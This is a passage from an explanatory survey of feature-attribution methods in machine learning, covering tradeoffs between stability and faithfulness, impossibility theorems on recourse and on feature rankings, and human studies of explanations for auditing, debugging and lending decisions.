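In a study, 65 graduate students still preferred the new heatmaps. Their average trust rating on a 1-to-5 scale was 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 for the adversarially trained one and 3.14 for the one with the filter. The students judged whether the heatmaps looked informative and convincing, and had no way to check what the networks had used. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) warn in *EvalAttAI* that robust networks can produce more plausible heatmaps without being easier to explain.

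To test this, they added a faint copy of the heatmap to the image and measured how far the network's accuracy fell, assuming that a more faithful heatmap would reduce it more. A Bayesian network, which estimates its own uncertainty, did consistently well when they used the input gradient, but robust networks in general did not. The test may be unfair to robust networks, because developers train them to withstand small changes to the image. Their accuracy could fall less even if the heatmap is just as faithful.

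### Retraining changes the model being explained

All these training methods produce a new model, and its explanations may not apply to the old one. Given their accuracies, the ordinary and adversarially trained Imagenette networks must disagree on at least a quarter of the test images. If a lender uses one model to refuse an applicant and then retrains it, a stable explanation of the new model doesn't explain the refusal.

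This is not a problem if the developer retrains the model before using it. The explanation and the decision then come from the same model, and the developer can weigh the loss of accuracy against the gain in stability. An outside auditor usually does not have this option, because the task is to examine the model the company uses. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may not be feasible.

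An auditor who can only query the model can still repeat each explanation to measure sampling noise, try other settings, and test the attributions with small perturbations. RRS requires access to the model's internal representations, but the output-based ratio does not. If an explanation is still unstable after the auditor has removed the noise, and the perturbation tests confirm the explanation at each input, the instability is a finding about the model and should be reported in the audit.

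## Proofs that no attribution method can have both properties

Tan and Tian proved that making SmoothGrad more stable can make it less faithful, but a better method might avoid this tradeoff. Two other papers each prove that no attribution method can have certain desirable properties all at once, though these properties differ from stability and faithfulness as defined so far.

### Pointing people towards a better decision

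Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study attributions that are meant to provide recourse, which means pointing people to a change that would get them a different decision. Suppose a person with features $x$ can move at most a distance $\delta$, perhaps with further limits, since nobody can get younger. Let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs that the person can reach and that would satisfy them, for example because the model would then approve their loan. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

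$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x)$$

In other words, the scores must point from $x$ towards at least one input that would help.

This requirement is lenient. The attribution can point in any helpful direction, the length of the vector doesn't matter, and if no change within reach would help, the attribution can be anything. The stability requirement is also lenient, because the attribution only has to be continuous. It can change steeply between nearby inputs but can't jump.

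Fokkema and colleagues prove that even recourse sensitivity and continuity can conflict. They assume that whether the user's goal is met depends only on the model's outputs before and after the input changes, and that the goal is neither impossible nor already met in every case. For any such goal and any limit $\delta$ on how far the user can change the input, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem does not show this for every model.

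Their simplest case is $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by at most 2.

1. Moving left by 2 changes the output by $(x-2)^2 - x^2 = 4 - 4x$, which is at least 1 if $x \le 0.75$. A shorter move to the left never helps where this one fails.
2. By symmetry, moving right helps if $x \ge -0.75$.
3. Below −0.75 only a move to the left helps, so the attribution must be negative. Above 0.75 it must be positive.
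4. A continuous attribution that goes from negative to positive has to equal zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75.
5. Recourse exists everywhere in that interval, and a score of zero points nowhere, so the attribution isn't recourse sensitive at that input.

A recourse-sensitive attribution therefore has to be discontinuous. For example, it could be −1 for every negative $x$ and 1 for every other $x$. Users at −0.001 and 0.001 would then get opposite advice, although both pieces of advice would work.

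The conflict depends on how far the user can change $x$. If the limit were 0.9, no user close to $x = 0$ could raise the output by 1. The attribution could then be zero at $x = 0$, and the ordinary gradient, $2x$, would have both properties.

The size of the jump also depends on the scale of the scores. An attribution of −0.001 on one side and 0.001 on the other is still recourse sensitive, and its max-sensitivity is only 0.002. The theorem rules out a finite Lipschitz value in this example, but not a small max-sensitivity. But if every attribution must have length 1, the jump is always 2.

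### Where existing methods fail

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients give continuous attributions in the paper's examples, so by the theorem each fails to provide recourse for some models. For the model $x^2$, SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for any smoothing width. At $x = 0$ the score is zero, although moving in either direction would increase $x^2$.

Fokkema and colleagues' example for Integrated Gradients is $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, with a baseline of zero and a user who wants to lower the output. The attribution is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at zero. At $x = 2$ it is −0.98, which under the definition means the user should move left. But moving left to 1 raises the output from 0.018 to 0.37, while moving right to 3 lowers it to 0.0001.

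Integrated Gradients may not be at fault here. Its score correctly indicates that the output is 0.98 lower at $x = 2$ than at the baseline. The definition treats every attribution as a direction in which to move the input, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores describe contributions relative to a baseline. The example does show that people shouldn't use such scores to decide how to change the input.

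The examples for LIME and SHAP use a model that accepts or rejects profile pictures. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the picture if the result is high enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and LIME with its default settings gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score. A second version of LIME, which treated the person and the background as two units, gave every pixel the same large positive score.

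None of this helps the user, because brightening or darkening the whole picture leaves the contrast unchanged. Darkening only the background would help. The gradient is zero, as it is for $x^2$ at zero, because the person and the background are equally bright on average. The model is a simple formula and the researchers tested it on 53 variants of one icon, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would have this problem.

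Counterfactual explanations, which show the user a nearby input with a better outcome, have the opposite weakness. They always provide recourse if it exists, but a small change in the input can change the recommendation abruptly. Suppose the model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1, and the explanation points to the nearest accepted input. Two people 0.01 to the left and right of the centre are told to move 0.99 in opposite directions, so their recommendations differ by 1.98 even though they are only 0.02 apart.

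### Recourse is a different demand from faithfulness

The attribution $2x$ for the model $x^2$ is a useful test of what the theorem implies about faithfulness. It is the exact gradient, and it has the lowest possible infidelity for Gaussian perturbations of any size. It is also stable, with a Lipschitz value of 2. It lacks only recourse at $x = 0$, where the model's slope is zero.

Conversely, the attribution that gives −1 to negative inputs and 1 to all others always provides recourse but describes the model poorly. At $x = 3$, for example, the slope is 6 but the attribution is 1. So neither faithfulness nor recourse guarantees the other. The theorem proves a conflict between stability and recourse, but in its simplest example stability and faithfulness don't conflict.

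*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves another limit on usefulness, without any stability requirement. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output) and linear (the attribution of a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions) can do no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, so making their scores more stable would not by itself remove this limit.

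### When recourse and continuity are compatible

Fokkema and colleagues prove that an attribution method can have both properties if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays within the set. Every rejected input then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which moves continuously as the rejected input moves, so the attribution can point to it.

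Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so does a lender that requires both an income above \$40,000 and savings above \$10,000. A lender that accepts either one does not, because when an applicant is about equally far from both thresholds, a tiny change in their finances can change which is nearer and switch the recommendation from saving more to earning more.

For users who can change only one feature, the paper gives an exact condition for when a continuous attribution can provide recourse. It must be possible to assign every input with some recourse a feature and a direction that would help there, so that regions with different assignments never touch. In the $x^2$ example, the regions for left and right have to meet somewhere, so no such attribution exists. The paper predicts similar failures for most nonlinear models, such as neural networks and decision trees. That seems plausible,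 but the paper doesn't measure how many people in a real system are near a jump in the attribution.

The set of inputs with more than one nearest accepted input has zero volume. The paper points out that these inputs still matter, because any input close to one of them has a near neighbour with a very different explanation.

### Returning a set of attributions

One way to avoid the impossibility is to give the user several directions, so that no one has to choose arbitrarily between two equally good options. With $f(x) = x^2$ and the numbers above, the explanation would contain only "left" below −0.75, both directions between −0.75 and 0.75, and only "right" above 0.75.

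Fokkema and colleagues present this as a preliminary idea, and it doesn't remove every jump. The option of moving left disappears at 0.75, so the full set of options still isn't continuous under the usual definition, which requires that options neither appear nor disappear suddenly. But the change is much milder because users just below and just above 0.75 share the option of moving right, so nobody gets advice that contradicts everything their neighbour was told.

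A second way to avoid the impossibility is to explain the decision in terms of more abstract features. In the circle example, every rejected person can be given the same advice, to move away from the centre. Similarly, the photo service could tell people to increase the contrast. This works if people understand the new features and the model is simple in terms of them.

If neither option is available, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, since recourse is meant to help the person get a better decision. Most people who want to change a decision would probably agree.

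### Rankings across equally good models

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, concerns a different kind of stability, namely whether the ranking of features by importance can stay the same when developers retrain the model. Ye and Farnia also studied retraining, but for saliency maps of individual images.

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two features plus noise. The features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98, like the perimeter and area of a tumour. Compare two models:

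$$f_A(x) = 1.2x_1 + 0.8x_2 \qquad f_B(x) = 0.8x_1 + 1.2x_2$$

Each model differs from the true sum by $0.2(x_1 - x_2)$, in opposite directions. Because the features are nearly equal, the mean squared difference is only 0.0016, compared with a variance of 3.96 for the sum. The two models are equally accurate, but $f_A$ relies more on the first feature and $f_B$ more on the second. Both belong to the same Rashomon set of almost equally accurate models.

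The paper measures a feature's importance by a single number for the whole dataset, such as its average absolute SHAP value. It then defines three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful:** the ranking places one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher importance.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features. This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

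Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must place one of the two features first, say $x_1$. Because it is stable, it must also place $x_1$ first for $f_B$. But $f_B$ relies more on $x_2$, so a faithful ranking would have to place $x_2$ first, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean, so its correctness isn't in doubt. But under these definitions, the proof doesn't need completeness. A ranking faithful to $f_A$ must place $x_1$ above $x_2$, and a ranking faithful to $f_B$ must do the reverse. No single ranking can do both, even if it leaves other pairs unranked, and a tie between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is faithful to neither model.

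Leaving features unranked therefore avoids the impossibility only if faithfulness is weakened so that a ranking may omit comparisons between features but must never contradict the model. Under this weaker definition, a method can have any two of the three properties but not all three.

The theorem also assumes most of what it concludes. If two models rank the features differently, no single ranking can match both, and the paper's appendix calls this version of the problem "trivially impossible". The more substantial question is when equally good models rank the features differently.

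### When equally good models disagree

The paper's argument is based on symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them in a model gives an equally accurate model with their importances reversed. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, each is equally likely to rank as more important, so two training runs produce opposite rankings half the time.

Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, increases the difference between the two features. The first feature the model uses absorbs most of the signal they share, leaving little for the other in later trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, describes this effect and finds that averaging over independently trained models largely removes it in a linear setting with high correlation. In the idealised theory, the first feature's importance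 is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is their correlation. For $\rho = 0.9$ this ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratios for trees of depth 1 and 3 were about 2.0 and 1.3.

The title of the impossibility paper refers to correlated features in general, but correlation isn't enough. These are some of its results for 50 boosted models trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, where a flip rate of 50% is the most possible:

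| Feature pair | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

In loan data from Lending Club, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order in the importance ranking was stable because age mattered about three times as much. For the order to be unstable, correlated features must also be similarly important.

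The paper doesn't settle how similar they must be. For a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, one table reports a flip rate of 48% and another reports zero.

Sampling noise in SHAP accounts for only part of the instability. Across 20 neural networks trained on the same breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of cases. When the researchers instead explained one network 20 times with different background samples of 50 rows, only 11% of pairs changed order that often. With samples of 200 rows, 4% did.

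The paper found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. The researchers trained 20 models on each dataset and counted the dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. They call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models will often miss an unstable pair. But the count can also be too high. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose true rate of changing order is 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance that at least one would exceed it is 79%. This may partly explain why 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features were counted as unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

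In a simulation of loan refusals, five of the features were correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Among 6,602 refused applicants, 43% had a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the researchers used.

The ranking can also flip when the scores barely change. At the input $(1, 1)$, observational SHAP, which shares credit between correlated features, gives the two features scores of 1.004 and 0.996 for $f_A$ and the reverse for $f_B$, so no score changes by more than 0.008. Interventional SHAP gives 1.2 and 0.8, so there the flip reflects a real difference between the models. The theorem covers both cases because it concerns only the order of the scores.

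### Leaving some features unranked

The paper's remedy, called DASH, averages each feature's importance over $M$ independently trained models. To decide whether two features have a reliable order, it computes

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average difference between their importances and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the features count as tied.

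The tie is essential because, if two features are interchangeable, the average difference between them is equally likely to be positive or negative, even as it shrinks with larger $M$. Averaging alone can stabilise the order only if one feature is more important on average. In a test on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7% while still ranking every pair, so most of those pairs must have had a real difference.

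When two features' attributions differ only slightly, ranking them consistently can require many models. For worst perimeter and worst area, the paper's formula gives about 120 models to bring the flip rate down to 5%. The paper reports a rate of 30% with 25 models and zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models for this test. If they drew each group without repeats, every group of 50 contained the same models, so the order could not have changed.

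A stricter approach ranks one feature above another only if that order holds in every model in the Rashomon set. This gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs undecided. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) studies this kind of consensus, and Caraker and colleagues cite it for the observation that rankings across equally good models are inherently partial. In the example of $f_A$ and $f_B$, the two features would stay unranked relative to each other, but both could still rank above a third feature that neither model uses.

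Both remedies describe what a group of models has in common. They could suit someone who, like Hancox-Li, wants explanations to reflect real patterns in the data, but they are less suitable for explaining a particular decision. If a lender uses $f_A$, reporting that the two features are tied hides that this model gives one of them 50% more weight.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns the Rashomon set, not a single deployed model. When they turned off the random sampling of rows and features in their boosting software, all 50 training runs on the same data gave the same ranking.

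When the model is fixed, the theorem does not rule out explanations that are both stable and faithful as defined earlier. Since $f_A$ and $f_B$ are linear, each has a perfectly stable and faithful explanation, $(1.2, 0.8)$ for $f_A$ and $(0.8, 1.2)$ for $f_B$, and these differ because the models differ.

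## Which uses call for stability and which for faithfulness

An explanation of a nonlinear model usually has to sacrifice some stability or some faithfulness. Many researchers think the right balance depends on the task. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, suggest that an engineer debugging a model may insist on faithfulness, while a layperson using the model's advice may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. They surveyed experts and crowd workers on which qualities matter for which uses. Because such surveys record what people think would help them, researchers have also run experiments to measure which qualities actually help.

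### Auditing and "what if" questions

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, ran the most direct test. Participants gave medical care to imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew about medicine. Each person did one of three tasks:

- **Forbidden feature:** decide whether a doctor had used an alien's glow, which the law forbids, to make a diagnosis.
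- **"What if":** decide whether an alien's risk score would go up or down after one measurement changed.
- **Prediction:** decide whether the model would classify an alien as healthy or sick.

A formula stood in for the doctor or the risk model, and an "alien researcher" supplied the attribution scores. Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. Faithful explanations followed the formula closely around each alien. Stable explanations gave every alien the same scores. Sparse explanations had only two nonzero scores, and the fourth type was both sparse and stable.

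The researchers recruited 287 people online and kept the 156 who passed comprehension checks, leaving 7 to 13 in each group. Participants studied ten solved examples and then answered 30 questions. Because many people never worked out how to use the explanations, the researchers also analysed the top-scoring half of each group separately.

| Task | All participants | Top half of each group |
|---|---|---|
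| Forbidden feature | Faithful beat the other three | Faithful beat the other three |
| "What if" | Stable beat sparse, but not faithful | Stable beat the other three |
| Prediction | Faithful beat sparse-and-stable, but not stable | Faithful beat both stable kinds |

The strong result for the forbidden feature, glow, is unsurprising. The doctor used glow for only some aliens, so an explanation that never changed couldn't help anyone tell which ones. With a faithful explanation, participants only had to check whether the score for glow was zero. Sparse explanations often left glow out because its effect was small, and one participant noticed that its score was zero even in examples where the doctor had broken the law.

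The "what if" result is weaker. The advantage of stable over faithful explanations appears only among the top half of each group, about five people. Some participants with stable explanations did well by ignoring them and working out rules from the solved examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that unchanging explanations may be easier to ignore. The study had no group without explanations, so it isn't clear how much the stable ones helped.

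The formula also suggests a different reading of the result, that the stable explanation got the direction of change right because it gave the slope of the underlying trend. The risk score was a sum of terms of the form $w_d x_d + 5\sin(20x_d)$, a steady trend plus a wave. For core temperature, the trend had a slope of 20. In one example, core temperature fell by 15, which lowered the trend by 300, while the wave could change the score by at most 10. With the wave included, the exact slope ranges from −80 to 120 and has the wrong sign at about 44% of inputs.

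For a change of 15, the stable explanation was also more faithful, but the researchers had measured faithfulness only for changes of about 0.05. Their result is good evidence that people need explanations that are faithful for changes of the size they are asking about. It doesn't show that people should give up faithfulness for stability.

The study also provides little evidence about how often the choice matters. The researchers first used small decision trees to simulate participants in 18 combinations of task, formula and type of user. They then tested real people only on combinations in which the simulated users' results differed. Of the 17 differences the simulations predicted, 7 appeared when all participants were included and 13 when only the top half were, and none was reversed.

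*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) reports a related study on housing data. Participants tried to raise a model's prediction by a fixed amount, changing one feature at a time and getting a new explanation after each change. They found this easier with a model trained to have better explanations. This supports the idea that explanations can help with "what if" questions, but the improvement came from changing the model rather than the balance between stability and faithfulness in its explanations.

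### Learning what an image classifier relies on

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people understand image classifiers, in experiments with 1,150 participants. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for new images without heatmaps. To do well, they had to learn the model's rule, including its mistakes.

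One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished leaves of two plant families by fine details such as veins and edges. A third often confused two kinds of fox. The table gives participants' accuracy relative to that of people who saw no heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit. Bold figures mark statistically significant improvements.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
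|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly with both the huskies and the leaves. The input gradient was among the worst methods for the huskies but tied for best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the input gradient breaks up a large region, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks, which makes it hard to see that the model uses the whole region. The veins of a leaf are already fine, so smoothing helps little.

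They also measured faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the model's score fell. Some of the most faithful methods by this measure were among the least useful to people. The researchers didn't measure stability.

Tadesse and colleagues cite this study as evidence that smoothness matters more than faithfulness for detecting bias. By smoothness they mean that neighbouring pixels in one heatmap have similar scores, which is different from stability. The methods differ in many other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of smoothness either.

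These results don't necessarily conflict with the alien experiment, in which faithful explanations were best for finding a forbidden feature. Participants in that experiment only had to read one number beside the word "glow", while people looking at a heatmap had to recognise a background among thousands of pixels. A background also covers many pixels, and the slope for each one can be a poor guide to what happens when they all change together.

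The picture-and-caption experiment by Yeh and colleagues supports this reading. They trained one model on pictures that always matched their captions, and it came to rely on the picture. They trained a second model on data where 60% of the pictures were replaced with one from another class, so it learned to use the caption. People were then asked which half of the image each model used, and they could usually tell only when shown the attribution that minimised infidelity. That attribution had zero infidelity for changes that removed half of the image, the same scale as the question. People were near chance with the three other methods. The infidelity of those methods ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, so a moderate improvement in faithfulness made no clear difference.

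### Setting the balance directly

If different tasks need different balances, developers need a way to set the balance. The weighted sum that Tadesse and colleagues minimise, shown earlier for two inputs, has this general form:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\lambda_F\int\|\phi(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\,dx\;+\;\lambda_R\iint\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|^2\,s(x,x')\,dx\,dx'$$

The first term is the explanation's distance from the model's gradient. The second is the difference between the explanations of each pair of inputs, multiplied by $s(x,x')$, which measures how similar the two inputs are. The developer sets the weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ and can add terms for smoothness and brevity.

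The first term is zero only if the attribution equals the gradient everywhere. If every pair of inputs counts as at least somewhat similar, the second term is zero only if the attribution is the same everywhere. Both can be zero only if the gradient is constant, which makes the model linear.

In their main experiments, the researchers explained a fixed set of $N$ inputs, replaced the integrals with sums, and treated all pairs as equally similar. Setting the derivative to zero then gives a simple solution:

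$$\phi(x) = (1-t)\,\nabla f(x) + t\,\bar g, \qquad t = \frac{2N\lambda_R}{\lambda_F + 2N\lambda_R}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient over all $N$ inputs. Raising $\lambda_R$ moves every explanation in a straight line from its own gradient towards the average. When the explanations have moved a fraction $t$ of the way, unfaithfulness is proportional to $t^2$ and instability to $(1-t)^2$, so halfway along, each is a quarter of its maximum.

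Changing the width of SmoothGrad or LIME doesn't give this kind of control, because its effect on stability and faithfulness depends on the model, as the earlier cubic and exponential examples showed. Combining several methods, as Decker and colleagues do, can target a chosen balance, but only within the range those methods allow.

The direct approach has practical limits. Stability is a relation between inputs, so explaining one input well requires explanations for others. For inputs that arrive later, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, which infers a function from noisy observations. They treat the gradients as such observations of the explanation they want. This worked on a ResNet-50, but they acknowledge that the method is hard to scale. They also haven't tested whether users do better when they can choose the balance between stability and faithfulness.

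### Seeing the whole range

A single map reflects one balance between stability and faithfulness, so a user can't tell which of its scores would stay the same under a different balance. In the earlier ripple example, $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$, the gradient at $x_2 = 0$ is $(3, 10)$, while the average gradient over many inputs is about $(3, 0)$. The optimal explanations therefore range from $(3, 10)$ through $(3, 5)$ to $(3, 0)$. A user who saw only $(3, 5)$ wouldn't know that the first feature's score is 3 at every balance, and so can be relied on whatever the weights, or that the second feature's score depends entirely on the weights.

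When all pairs of inputs count equally, the maps at the two ends of the range determine all the maps in between, so two maps are enough. If only nearby inputs count as similar, fast variations in the gradient fade before slow ones as the weight on stability rises, so the intermediate maps also show how local each effect is.

### Debugging a misclassification

Ye and Farnia say that debugging calls for faithfulness, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would include noisy pixels in an explanation meant for debugging. In the ripple example, for instance, suppose the correct output for the input $(0.001, -0.0005)$ is positive. The first feature contributes 0.003, but the ripple subtracts about 0.0048, so the output is wrongly negative. The gradient there is about $(3, 8.8)$, which gives the developer a reason to look at the second feature. The stable attribution $(3, 0)$ gives that feature zero, even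 though it caused the error.

However, the gradient is not always the right choice for debugging. At $x_2 = -0.00157$ the ripple subtracts its full 0.01, but its slope is almost zero, so the gradient would not reveal the cause either. The developer would find the cause by setting the second feature to zero and seeing the output rise. Explaining why an input failed often requires considering a larger change than the gradient describes.

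Even a faithful attribution may not be enough. In the experiment with the two kinds of fox, the model had misclassified half of the images shown to participants, and none of the six methods helped them. Colin and colleagues think this is because heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts did. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the developer still doesn't know whether the model responded to their shape, size or colour, and adjusting the balance between stability and faithfulness won't reveal it.

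### Auditing for a forbidden feature

Suppose a lender's model uses gender only for applicants with a short credit history. Of 100 applicants, five have a correct gender score of −1, and the other 95 have a score of zero. At the stable end of Tadesse and colleagues' range, everyone gets the average score, −0.05. An auditor can no longer see which five people the model treated differently, and may dismiss such a small score as noise. The other 95 would also seem to have a complaint, although the model never used their gender.

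If the model also raised the scores of five other applicants by the same amount because of their gender, the average would be zero, and the stable explanation would show neither effect.

Faithfulness should therefore come first in an audit. An auditor may still want a summary across all applicants, but should calculate it from the individual scores, for example by counting how many are not zero. Averaging the scores before anyone has looked at them can destroy the evidence.

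### Learning about a disease

Doctors may want to learn about a disease from a model. Ye and Farnia mention a study that used saliency maps to find the region of retinal photographs related to anaemia, and another in which the maps could help clinicians diagnose knee injuries from MRI scans. They argue this use calls for stability, because a medical finding shouldn't depend on which patients happened to be in the training set.

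Stability here means stability under retraining. A faithful map of one network can't show a researcher that an equally accurate network might highlight a different part of the retina. In Ye and Farnia's ImageNet experiment, the unsmoothed maps of two such networks had few top pixels in common. The researcher has to train several networks and compare their maps, because making one network's maps less sensitive to small changes in the input wouldn't reveal these differences.

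But a pattern that survives retraining can still come from a flaw in the data, like the reliance on X-ray markers described earlier, and someone who starts by looking for shared patterns may mistake it for a discovery. It therefore makes sense to first use faithful explanations to check that the model isn't relying on something medically irrelevant, and only then to look for patterns that several networks share.

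There is little evidence from human studies about this use. The leaf experiment comes closest, since non-experts had to learn an unfamiliar visual rule from a model. The raw gradient helped them as much as SmoothGrad did. This suggests that discovery doesn't always need smoothing, although the participants were learning the model's rule and didn't test whether it was true of plants.

### Who sets the weight?

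A serious objection to adjustable explanations is that the provider can choose a misleading balance between stability and faithfulness. Bove and colleagues discuss settings where the provider's interests differ from the user's, so the provider may select an explanation that doesn't serve the user. A lender that wanted to hide its use of gender could choose the stable end of the range and accurately call the result an optimal explanation.

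The usual reply is that the lender can disclose the weight and the test scale. Tadesse and colleagues argue that users who know how faithful or brief an explanation is can tell what it is good for. Liao and colleagues similarly list as a criterion that an explanation should include its limitations, such as the conditions under which it holds.

This is a good reply, but the same published weights can produce very different explanations, because $t$ in the solution above also depends on the number of inputs. With $\lambda_F = 1$ and $\lambda_R = 0.005$, explaining 100 inputs gives $t = 0.5$, while explaining 1,000 gives $t = 0.91$, which is close to the stable end. The lender would also need to disclose which inputs it used, how it measured similarity, and how faithful and stable the result was.

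Most loan applicants couldn't interpret those figures. Almost half of Nofshin and colleagues' participants failed basic comprehension checks about much simpler explanations. Applicants would probably learn more from the scores at both ends of the range, with a plain warning wherever the two sets disagree. They would still have to trust the lender's calculations, since they can't query the model. An auditor with access to the model could repeat the calculations. A regulator could set the balance for each use in advance, so lenders couldn't choose it after seeing the results.
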